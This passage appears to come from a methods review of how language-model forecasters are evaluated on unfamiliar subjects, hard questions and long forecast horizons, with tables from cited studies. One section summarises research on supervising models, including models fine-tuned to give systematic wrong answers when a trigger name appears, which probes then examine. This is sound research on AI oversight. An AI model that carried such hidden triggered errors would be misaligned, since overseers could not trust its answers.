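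When areas are small, the worst one looks bad partly by chance. If six areas have 50 independent questions each, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the forecaster is equally good at all six, the worst area will on average score about 0.045 worse than the mean. With 500 questions each, the gap is about 0.014. An evaluator should compare the worst area's gap with the one expected by chance before concluding that the subject is special. The worst area still deserves attention, because the subject of a target question may not resemble the average of six areas that happen to have plenty of resolved questions.

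### Three places to withhold a subject

The steps above withhold the sixth area only from the recalibration. Anyone who can collect the model's forecasts can do this, but the model may have trained on thousands of questions about that area.

A stricter design withholds the subject from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a forecaster. The evaluator has to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each subject left out. The strictest design withholds the subject from pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text. For a general language model, someone would have to remove everything about, say, medicine, including passing mentions in novels and court reports, and then train a new model for each subject. Only a developer could afford that, and outsiders usually can't check what a developer's collection contains.

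Most studies therefore stop at recalibration or fine-tuning, and many fine-tuning studies leave no subject out. Turtel and colleagues drew their 7,076 training questions and their held-out questions from the same dataset, which covers politics, geopolitics, economics, business, science and sports. A good score on the held-out questions shows that the training carried over to new events in those subjects. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) come closer to holding out a subject in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They describe test sets built from Al Jazeera and Sky Sports as outside the distribution of their forecaster's training questions. The format of the questions changes along with the theme, so a drop in score on these sets wouldn't be due to subject alone.

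Withholding a subject from pretraining may also be harsher than the shift it is meant to imitate. A language model asked about the fifty-year effects of a policy has been pretrained on plenty of economics and history, but it has not been trained on forecasts of that kind with known outcomes. Withholding a subject only from fine-tuning imitates this gap more closely.

### Recalibrating for a subject nobody has seen

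An evaluator who expects unfamiliar questions can practise on unfamiliar questions of another kind. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with a model that answers questions about a passage of text. They trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a second dataset it had never seen. The system could decline to answer, and they measured its coverage at 80% accuracy, which is the largest share of questions it could answer while getting 80% of those answers right.

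They then trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Its seven features were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included a third dataset, also unfamiliar to the model but known to the developer. They averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose, from five unfamiliar datasets, one as known to the developer and another as unknown.

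| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% |
| Best possible with this model | 74.9% |

The known unfamiliar data added 2.4 points, less than half the calibrator's gain from SQuAD alone. The gain was larger when the known and unknown datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both take their passages from web snippets, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

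The experiment also shows why a single correction works poorly across subjects. When the model gave its answer a probability of 60%, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. A formula that uses only the stated probability can't fix both errors. The calibrator did better only because it also used information such as the length of the passage.

In a forecasting pool with six areas, an evaluator could copy this design by fitting on four areas, using a fifth as the known unfamiliar one, and testing on the sixth. The areas can be assigned to these roles in 30 ways. The evaluator can compare correction methods on the fifth area as often as necessary, as long as they do not use the sixth until the final test.

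### Fine-tuning without the subject

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to add a confidence, such as "61%", to each answer on some elementary arithmetic tasks and tested it on others. They called the suite of problems CalibratedMath. The training problems all involved addition or subtraction, and the target confidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of the same type.

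One test set, Multi-answer, had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The other, Multiply-divide, had harder problems with a single answer. The score is 100 times the Brier score of the stated confidence. The baseline gives every answer the same confidence, using the constant that worked best in training.

| | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
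| Fine-tuned stated confidence | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The stated confidence easily beat the constant on Multi-answer but did not beat it on Multiply-divide. The Multi-answer result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on Multi-answer, so a constant carried over from training was bound to do badly. A constant equal to the true accuracy on the test set can never score worse than 25, and it might have matched the fine-tuned model's 22.0. Lin and colleagues showed that some calibration survived a change of task, but their baseline doesn't separate this from the effect of an easier test set.

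*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, using hypotheses from biology instead of arithmetic. Its 96,000 training questions cover three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. Each question states a hypothesis, lists up to 16 related experimental results, and asks for the probability that the hypothesis is true. The answers come from published experiments, not future events. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses in each area were true, so no constant forecast can beat the Brier score of 0.25 from always answering 50%.

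They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, on all three areas and three more copies on two areas each. They tested every copy on 2,000 questions per area.

| Area left out | Brier score, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the other two areas | Fine-tuned on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
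| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Fine-tuning on other areas helped in all three cases, but it beat always saying 50% in only one. The mean loss relative to the copy trained on all three areas was 0.085, and the worst was 0.146.

Decomposing the Brier score explains the pattern. The copies kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. On the genetic variants, resolution was 0.005 for the copy that had not trained on them and 0.105 for the copy that had. Igoe and colleagues conclude that calibration carries over to a new area, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones does not.

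The calibration result needs two qualifications. First, the model started out so poorly calibrated that getting most of the improvement still leaves a lot of error. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency (the square root of the reliability term) fell from 29–36 percentage points to 15–23 without training on the area, compared with 6–10 after training on it. Second, half of the hypotheses were true in every area. The model's probabilities were generally too low before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned copy could correct much of this in any area by learning that half of all hypotheses are true. Forecasting subjects don't share a base rate, so learning the base rate of some subjects could make forecasts worse on a new one.

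Related questions are also hard to keep apart. One question's answer can appear as evidence in another, and in this dataset 53% of the test answers on genetic variants had appeared this way in the training or validation material. Removing those questions changed the fine-tuned models' average Brier scores by no more than 0.005, so the overlap doesn't explain the 0.146 loss. The copy trained on genetic variants gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before reading any evidence. It had evidently learned patterns specific to the area that training on drugs or cancer genes didn't provide.

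The probes in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) carried over even less. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal states, here to estimate how confident the model will be in its answer. Probes trained on one dataset worked on others that required similar reasoning, but the calibration gains were inconsistent when probes were trained in one domain (factual recall, logic or mathematics) and tested in another. These tests have fixed answers, so the results are only suggestive for forecasting.

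### A later date is not a new subject

Withholding a subject from pretraining is so difficult that researchers have looked for indirect evidence instead. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked whether familiarity with a subject still helps when every test observation is newer than the model. They tested time-series models, which continue a sequence of past numbers. Their results are about numerical forecasts, not language models or event probabilities, but the problem is the same.

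The study compared 13 forecasting methods: four classical statistical ones, three trained separately on each dataset, and six pretrained models. The data came from five subjects: Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. Splitting the page views into daily, weekly and monthly series made seven groups. Every method forecast from 1 January 2026, after the release of all six pretrained models, so none of those models could have trained on the outcomes.

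The pretrained models won in five groups, lost to a classical method on electricity, and did no better than anything else on exchange rates. Their largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best of them had 28% less error than the best classical method. TimesFM, one of the pretrained families, had been trained mostly on Wikipedia page views up to late 2023, according to its developers.

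To check whether page views simply suit pretrained models, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against one another on each series, which cancelled out differences in difficulty between series. The TimesFM models placed on average 0.53 ranks ahead of the Chronos family on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 ahead on the other four subjects. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a date split removes memory of particular observations but leaves familiarity with the subject.

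The evidence is an association based on one training collection and one matching subject, and they describe the effect as modest. Their results suggest it accounts for only a small part of the gain on Wikipedia. On the weekly series, the best Chronos model had about 26% less error than the best classical method, close to TimesFM's 28%. On the monthly series, Chronos was marginally ahead. Chronos may also have trained on page views, but a firm answer would require fuller disclosure of each model's training data.

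They also measured calibration, using 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

| Group | Gain of best pretrained model over best classical method | How often the pretrained models' 80% intervals contained the outcome (average of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 26% | 78% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 28% | 74% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 17% | 72% |
| Weather | 13% | 74% |
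| Air quality | 13% | 74% |
| Electricity | −11% | 66% |
| Exchange rates | not significant | 73% |

Every pretrained model was overconfident on average, with its intervals containing the outcome 71% to 75% of the time. Results for single models and groups ranged from 62% to 82%. The three automatic classical methods were underconfident, at 85% to 89%. The pretrained models' intervals were worst on electricity, where the models also lost to a classical method. But their intervals contained the outcome too rarely on Wikipedia as well, so familiarity with a subject improved accuracy without making the intervals reliable. A forecaster can therefore already be miscalibrated on the familiar part from which its degradation is measured.

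### Scores by subject

Results broken down by subject are much more common than holdouts, and readers can easily confuse the two. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 resolved questions, 25 in each of six areas. They started with about 10,000 market questions from January to July 2025 and removed trivial and personal ones. The models answered once without outside information and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

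| Area | Lowest and highest of the four models, no news | Average, no news | Average, with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 64–72% | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 64–72% | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 48–60% | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 40–56% | 47% | 59% |

News improved forecasts in finance and sports but worsened them in entertainment and technology. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS for an academic programme and correctly answered "yes". The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to "no".

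The tables don't include base rates, which could explain much of the spread. If 21 of the 25 geopolitics questions resolved "no", someone who always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time, and a constant forecast of 16% would have a Brier score of 0.134. GPT-5's accuracy on these questions was 84%, and its Brier score was 0.14. With 25 questions, each accuracy figure also has a standard error of 7 to 10 points. The gap between geopolitics and finance is therefore probably real, but most of the smaller gaps could be chance.

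The paper's Brier scores are less trustworthy than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, even with every correct answer at 50% and every wrong one at 100%. The likely cause is that models were prompted for an answer and a "confidence", which was then scored as the probability of "yes". In one published example, a model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of "yes". In another, the answer was "no" with a confidence of 0.85, which Karkar and Chopra read as high confidence in "no". Scoring that as an 85% chance of "yes" would heavily penalize a correct answer.

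Li and colleagues collected 3,000 Polymarket questions across nine areas, which gives larger samples. About half resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards. The table covers these later questions, except those on finance and entertainment, which had 14 each. It includes Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 because all of the later questions resolved after Opus 4.1's listed cutoff of March 2025, and nearly all resolved after Opus 4.6's cutoff of August 2025. It leaves out Sonnet 4.6 because more than 40% of the later questions resolved before its listed cutoff of January 2026, so its subject scores could reflect memory as well as forecasting.

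| Area | Questions | Brier score, Opus 4.1 | Brier score, Opus 4.6 | Share of "yes" answers at which a constant forecast would match Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 12% |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 14% |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 20% |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 21% |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 23% |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 27% |
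| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 29% |

Li and colleagues' reference score of 0.216 covers all the later questions together, and corresponds to about 32% of the answers being "yes" (or 68%, which is less likely on Polymarket). The base rates for individual areas are missing, so the last column shows the rate at which Opus 4.1 would have no skill in each area. If 14% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew only that rate would have matched the model's 0.123. If 32% did, the model did far better than such a forecaster. Without the base rate, we can't tell whether Opus 4.1 was good at forecasting weather or the weather questions were easy.

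Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best area and Opus 4.6's worst, on the same 34 questions. Those questions may come from only a handful of events, so one or two surprises could account for much of the difference. Half of all the questions fall under "other", which would be useless as a held-out fold because it isn't a subject and probably contains questions related to those in the other eight areas.

Even with base rates, neither table would show how well the models forecast on an unfamiliar subject, because nobody withheld any subject from them. Differences in one forecaster's scores across subjects reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as skill, and the uneven effect of the date instruction suggested that they also reflect leakage that varies by subject. Holding out a subject cancels the effect of difficulty, because it compares two forecasters on the same questions, one prepared with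 that subject and one without.

The biology experiment shows that a subject area can have the best score when it is included in training and the worst when it is held out. After training on all three areas, the model scored best on genetic variants, at 0.154, and worst on drugs and gene activity, at 0.206. When each area was left out of training in turn, genetic variants had the worst score, at 0.299. The model had done well on genetic variants because it had trained on them. Target questions by definition have no resolved questions of their own kind to train on, so the first set of scores would have wrongly suggested that genetics was the safest subject on which to trust the model.

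## Splitting by difficulty

A subject can be new to a forecaster and still have many easy questions, if plenty of evidence points one way. Many uncheckable questions, however, have very little evidence of any kind. A split by difficulty imitates this by using easy resolved questions as the familiar part and holding out the hard ones to stand in for uncheckable questions.

The evaluator ranks the questions by some measure of difficulty, keeps roughly the easiest third, hides the hardest third, and drops the rest so that borderline questions don't blur the comparison. The evaluator then recalibrates as in the subject split, fitting the correction on the easy questions, applying it unchanged to the hard ones, and comparing it with a correction fitted on other hard questions.

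A correction fitted on easy questions can make forecasts on hard questions worse. Suppose a forecaster is too cautious on easy questions, where events given 90% happen 97% of the time, and too confident on hard ones, where events given 65% happen 55% of the time. The correction fitted on the easy questions has a slope of about 1.6, which turns 65% into 73% and makes the expected Brier score on those hard questions about 0.02 worse.

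### Why the outcome can't decide which questions were hard

Choosing hard questions by the size of the forecaster's errors can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. The forecasts for the 20 events that didn't happen have the largest errors, so the evaluator labels those questions hard and holds them out.

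| | Easy part (80 smallest errors) | Hard part (20 largest errors) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share that happened | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The forecasts seem badly calibrated on the hard part, and their Brier score is 0.60 worse there, although nothing is wrong with them. Recalibrating on the easy part makes the hard part's score even worse. Every event in the easy part happened, so the correction raises 80% forecasts to 100%, and the hard part then scores 1.00, the worst possible.

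Sorting by someone else's error has the same problem. If the crowd gave 70% to each of the 100 events, its largest errors would fall on the same 20. Pooling the errors of many models doesn't help either, because they may all have been right to give 80% to an event that didn't happen. Pooling does work for questions with fixed answers, such as maths problems, where failure by thousands of models shows that a question is hard for models.

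### Measures that ignore the outcome

The evaluator therefore needs a measure of difficulty that someone could have recorded on the as-of date. Three candidates are how close the crowd forecast is to 50%, how much forecasters disagree, and how long an expert would need to reach a considered answer. These measures can rank the same question very differently, as these invented examples show.

| Question | Crowd forecast | Disagreement | Expert time |
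|---|---|---|---|
| Will this coin land heads? | Hard (50%) | Easy (everyone says 50%) | Easy (seconds) |
| Will this little-known start-up survive three years? | Hard (50%) | Easy (everyone uses the same base rate) | Hard (weeks of research) |
| Will a pandemic kill a tenth of humanity by 2100? | Easy (2%) | Hard (estimates differ tenfold) | Hard (months) |

The crowd forecast is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect, but it doesn't show whether the odds are well understood or the evidence is thin. It also makes every rare event look easy, a serious flaw if the target questions are about unlikely catastrophes. A market price may be near 50% only because few people have traded. Even a perfect forecaster's expected raw Brier score is 0.20 worse on events with a 50% chance than on events with a 5% chance.

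Disagreement among forecasters contains information that the average forecast leaves out. Suppose the average forecast on two questions is 60%, but most forecasters are between 53% and 67% on one and between 40% and 80% on the other. The evidence on the second is probably weaker or harder to interpret. But forecasters can also agree because they lack the same information or copy one another, and disagree because they interpret an ambiguous question differently. For rare events, the evaluator should compare odds rather than percentage points, because forecasts of 0.2% and 2% differ tenfold but are only 1.8 points apart.

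Expert time is expensive to estimate, and it measures only the effort a question takes. An expert may reach a clear answer after a month of work on one question, but no amount of work will improve a forecast of a fair coin toss.

A fourth option is to split by a separate reference model's expected error, estimated before the outcome is known. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a distribution of plausible probabilities. They trained it on the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts for resolved Metaculus and Polymarket questions. On later questions, forecasts with a wider predicted distribution tended to have worse Brier scores. The original models' stated confidence poorly predicted their errors.

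Part of that result is automatic, because the variance of a distribution of this type tends to be largest when the average is near 50%, and forecasts near 50% have worse expected Brier scores. An evaluator should check that the measure still predicts errors among questions with similar average forecasts. The reference model also has blind spots, which the model under test may share.

Polymarket publishes a price rather than each trader's forecast, so Dai and colleagues used the spread of prices between a market's opening and its close. This spread measures how much the price moved, and late prices move towards the outcome. To rank questions for a split, an evaluator would therefore have to discard every price from after the as-of date.

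### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench uses realised error, but subtracts it from the forecaster's score instead of sorting questions by it. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore the crowd-anchored score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | 80 events that happened | 20 that didn't | Average |
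|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's squared error | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Market's squared error | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted score | −0.12 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

The average of −0.04 correctly shows that the perfect forecaster beat the market. But an evaluator who reported the adjusted score only for the questions with the largest market error would conclude that the same forecaster lost by 0.28. The adjustment is sound for a whole pool or for groups chosen in advance, but misleading for groups chosen by the difficulty it estimates.

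Bastani and colleagues estimate difficulty and ability together for the database questions, much as item response theory (IRT) does for test questions and students. *An IRT forecasting model* applies that theory to probability forecasts, because a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. Both methods still count an event that surprised everyone as difficult.

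According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by ordinary Brier scores. In real data, the adjustment uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, which has an advantage over the price forecasters see, from about ten days earlier. On 3,175 resolved questions, the earlier price scored 0.084 and the later one 0.077, so a forecaster who copied the price it was shown would look about 0.008 worse than the market.

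The published leaderboard adds the pool's average difficulty back to the adjusted score and converts the total to the Brier Index, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. In April 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3. By August it was 75.6. Their forecasts dated from July 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed, but the pool's average difficulty had risen by 37%. The adjusted score is therefore better to report for a split.

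### Results by market uncertainty

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with market prices on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, at several points in each market's life. It grouped the results by how close the price was to 50%. The skill scores use the market price as the reference, so a positive score means the model beat the market.

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Models that beat the market | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of the ten models |
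|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.13 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | 2 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| 40–60% | 129 | 7 | +0.30 | +0.06 |

Compared with the market, the models did best on the hardest questions, which is the pattern that Dominus found on ForecastBench.

This doesn't mean the models' forecasts were more accurate on hard questions. If prices were calibrated, the market would score about 0.05 on events priced at 5% and 0.25 on events priced at 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 would then score about 0.08 on the first group and 0.175 on the second. Its raw score would get worse by roughly 0.095, while its score relative to the market would improve by about 0.11. An evaluator could therefore report a large degradation using raw scores, or none using scores relative to the market.

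Using the market price both to sort the questions and as the benchmark for scoring forecasts also makes the results harder to interpret, because a price near 50% leaves the most room for another forecaster to do better. Lee and colleagues warn that their grouping shows where models are competitive with the market and doesn't measure the questions' intrinsic difficulty. A second benchmark that wasn't used for sorting, such as a panel of skilled forecasters, would help.

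The figures are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the same market can appear in the table up to five times, so the 129 forecasts in the last row may come from as few as 26 markets. The models also searched the web with a date filter, and any outcomes that leaked through it would help most on hard questions. When Claude disagreed with a price of 40–60% by more than 20 points, it was on the right side 81% of the time, in 68 cases. It may have found evidence that traders missed, or it may have read pages containing later information.

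Difficult questions are also scarce in some pools. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so a held-out set of the hardest third would include many questions the crowd was fairly sure about.

### Training on easy questions to answer hard ones

Researchers studying how to supervise AI systems have used difficulty splits for a similar reason. People can't reliably label the hardest problems, so these researchers want to train a model on easy problems and trust it on the harder ones.

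In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this on school science, high-school and college STEM questions, general knowledge and maths word problems. They measured hardness in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating, the number of reasoning steps, and the loss of smaller models. For each measure, they gave Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. They mainly put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, but also tried fine-tuning the model and training a small classifier on its internal states.

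They reported the share of the supervision gap that easy examples recovered:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 57% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 70% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy examples recovered between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones were more expensive or had more labelling errors. The share recovered fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college STEM questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

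An evaluator can compute the same ratio for a forecasting split from three Brier scores on the hard questions: with no correction, with a correction based on easy questions, and with one based on hard questions. The ratio is unstable if the correction based on hard questions barely improves the score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes on the models' internal states, using only the easiest 25% of Alice's questions, and tested them on the hardest 25% of Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number, and for some language tasks they based it on how other models performed.

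The test measured whether a probe could separate true answers from false ones in Bob's prompts, where the model's own output was often wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the floor, set by probes that had learned Bob's errors, averaged 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

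These results provide little evidence about calibration, because Hase and colleagues measured the share of correct answers and Mallen and colleagues measured how well a probe ranked true answers above false ones. A model could improve on both measures while all of its probabilities were too high.

Dai and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction for Qwen3-32B on Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied it to 3,208 Kalshi questions. The model had done much worse on the Kalshi questions than on the others, with Brier scores of 0.238 and 0.158.

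| | Brier score before correction | After | ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Kalshi | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.097 | 0.148 |

The correction helped on the original platforms but made results worse on Kalshi. The calibrator based on a small language model, which also reads the question, did better, lowering the Kalshi Brier score to 0.228 and the ECE to 0.059. The platform changed along with the difficulty, which may also have changed the base rate, so this is only indirect evidence about a difficulty split.

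### Later challenges to the easy-to-hard result

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker transfer from easy to hard questions. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated the difficulty of the questions by applying item response theory to the answers of more than 4,000 models, then sorted the questions by difficulty into ten bins. They fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and accuracy on distant bins sometimes fell below that of the original model. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit shrank quickly from the middle bins upwards.

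The choice of difficulty measure may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and question length, correlated little or not at all with difficulty for models. Questions chosen as hard by school grade may therefore include many that are easy for models, which would make transfer look better than it is.

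The two studies also define success differently. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain over the original model and left out cases where training and test questions came from the same difficulty bin, so their results don't show how much of the possible gain the easy questions recovered. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin produced almost no gain. Easy questions could teach little, or there could have been little to gain. The MMLU-Pro results are harder to reconcile with the other study, because training on some bins helped but training on bins far from the test questions in difficulty didn't.

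Results since then are mixed. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on only grade-school maths problems and training on only very hard ones gave final average scores within two points of each other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) is less encouraging and closer to the problem of target questions. It tested easy-to-hard and other methods on data that included impossible tasks, and found that they were often overconfident on normative questions. It concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealised datasets.

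### Whether hard questions resemble uncheckable ones

The case for a difficulty split is that hard questions and target questions both leave a forecaster with scarce or conflicting evidence. To stay calibrated, the forecaster has to notice this and move its probabilities towards a sensible base rate. A forecaster who gives 90% to hard events that happen 60% of the time has failed to notice how poor its evidence is, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on questions nobody can check.

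The objection to splitting by difficulty is that experts can settle the hard questions in these experiments. Mallen and colleagues explain that they needed such questions to have correct answers to score against, but a model may have read those answers. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model already has, and college textbooks contain many answers to college questions. If nobody has settled a question, there is no written answer for easy examples to draw out. The 70–100% recovered on college questions may therefore be far too optimistic for target questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same hope for training on tasks that are easy to supervise. If a model's behaviour generalised predictably, nobody would need to evaluate it on the hard task. Otherwise, getting better at evaluating the hard task would make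 it possible to validate the easy task as a substitute.

The argument depends on whether a model's confidence comes from having the answer or from judging how good the evidence is. An evaluator can partly test this by combining the difficulty split with a date split, holding out questions that were hard on the as-of date and that nobody could settle until after the model's cutoff. Hase and colleagues recommend something similar, because they couldn't rule out that their models had memorised the test questions. A forecaster that remains calibrated on these questions can't be relying on stored answers, although it may still rely on expert analysis in its training data.

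Splitting by both resolution date and difficulty leaves few questions. Of 1,000 resolved questions, perhaps half resolved after the cutoff, and the hardest quarter of those is only 125. Even if the questions were independent, comparing these with the 125 easiest from the same period could reliably detect a worsening of the Brier score only if it were about 0.09 or more.

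## Splitting by forecast horizon

Most questions are harder to answer further in advance, and the question about the fifty-year policy has a much longer horizon than any resolved question. A split by forecast horizon imitates this gap by holding out the forecasts with the longest lead times.

### Staleness and lead time

Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff is 1 January 2026, it makes a forecast on 1 July 2026, and the question resolves on 1 January 2027. The model's staleness is six months and the forecast's lead time is also six months. Writing $t_c$ for the cutoff, $t_f$ for the forecast date and $t_r$ for the resolution date,

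$$t_r - t_c = (t_f - t_c) + (t_r - t_f).$$

The year between cutoff and resolution is the sum of the two. In this invented example, the same model makes two more forecasts on equally difficult questions.

| Forecast date | Resolution date | Staleness | Lead time | Cutoff to resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.18 |
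| 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 0.22 |
| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 0.19 |

Six more months of lead time lowered the score by 0.04, and six more months of staleness lowered it by 0.01. A study that records only the time from cutoff to resolution would put the last two rows in the same group. It would find a drop of anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, depending on its mix of forecasts, and could not show whether lead time or staleness caused it. Zhang and Stadie's comparison of earlier and later questions has this limitation because they sorted the questions by resolution date.

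A search engine can reduce staleness but not lead time. On 1 July, a model that can search may read about the events of January to June, which removes much of its staleness if the search finds the right news and the model understands it. But nothing published by 1 July reports what happened afterwards, so the lead time is still six months. For a question that resolves in 2076, six months of staleness is about 1% of the gap between cutoff and resolution. An evaluator who wants to imitate such a question should therefore vary the lead time and keep staleness constant.

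### Forecasting the same question several times

One way to vary lead time is to ask for forecasts of the same question on several dates. The subject, wording and outcome stay the same, so a change in score can't come from a change of questions. But a model's cutoff and the question's resolution date are fixed, so shortening the lead time by a month adds a month of staleness. A model without search has the same information on every date, so its forecast should hardly change.

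In *TimeSeek*, Lee and colleagues used this design on 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five subject areas. Ten models forecast each market at five checkpoints, after 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the time between its opening and close. They forecast both with and without date-filtered web search, and never saw the market price. The markets lasted between 2 and 337 days, with a median of 89, so the longest lead time was about 334 days. The table gives skill scores for two of the models, relative to the market price at each checkpoint.

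| Share of market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2, search | GPT-5.2, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.17 | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.68 | −0.34 | −0.47 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.98 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 99% | −0.83 | −2.21 | −0.96 | −1.85 |

The models' skill scores fall as the lead time gets shorter because the market improves faster than they do. If a model's forecasts without search stay the same, its raw Brier score is constant and the whole fall in its skill score comes from the market. Claude's figures would then imply that the market's Brier score fell to 32% of its opening value by the last checkpoint, and GPT-5.2's would imply 31%. The two implied values also agree to within five percentage points at the other checkpoints, which supports the assumption.

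On the same assumption, the models' raw Brier scores with search were about one and a half times as high at the first checkpoint as at the last, while the market's was about three times as high. Long lead times made all the forecasts worse, especially the market's. An evaluator who held out the forecasts with long lead times would therefore find that the models did worse on them by raw score but better relative to the market. The relative improvement doesn't show that the models would do well on target questions, which may have no market.

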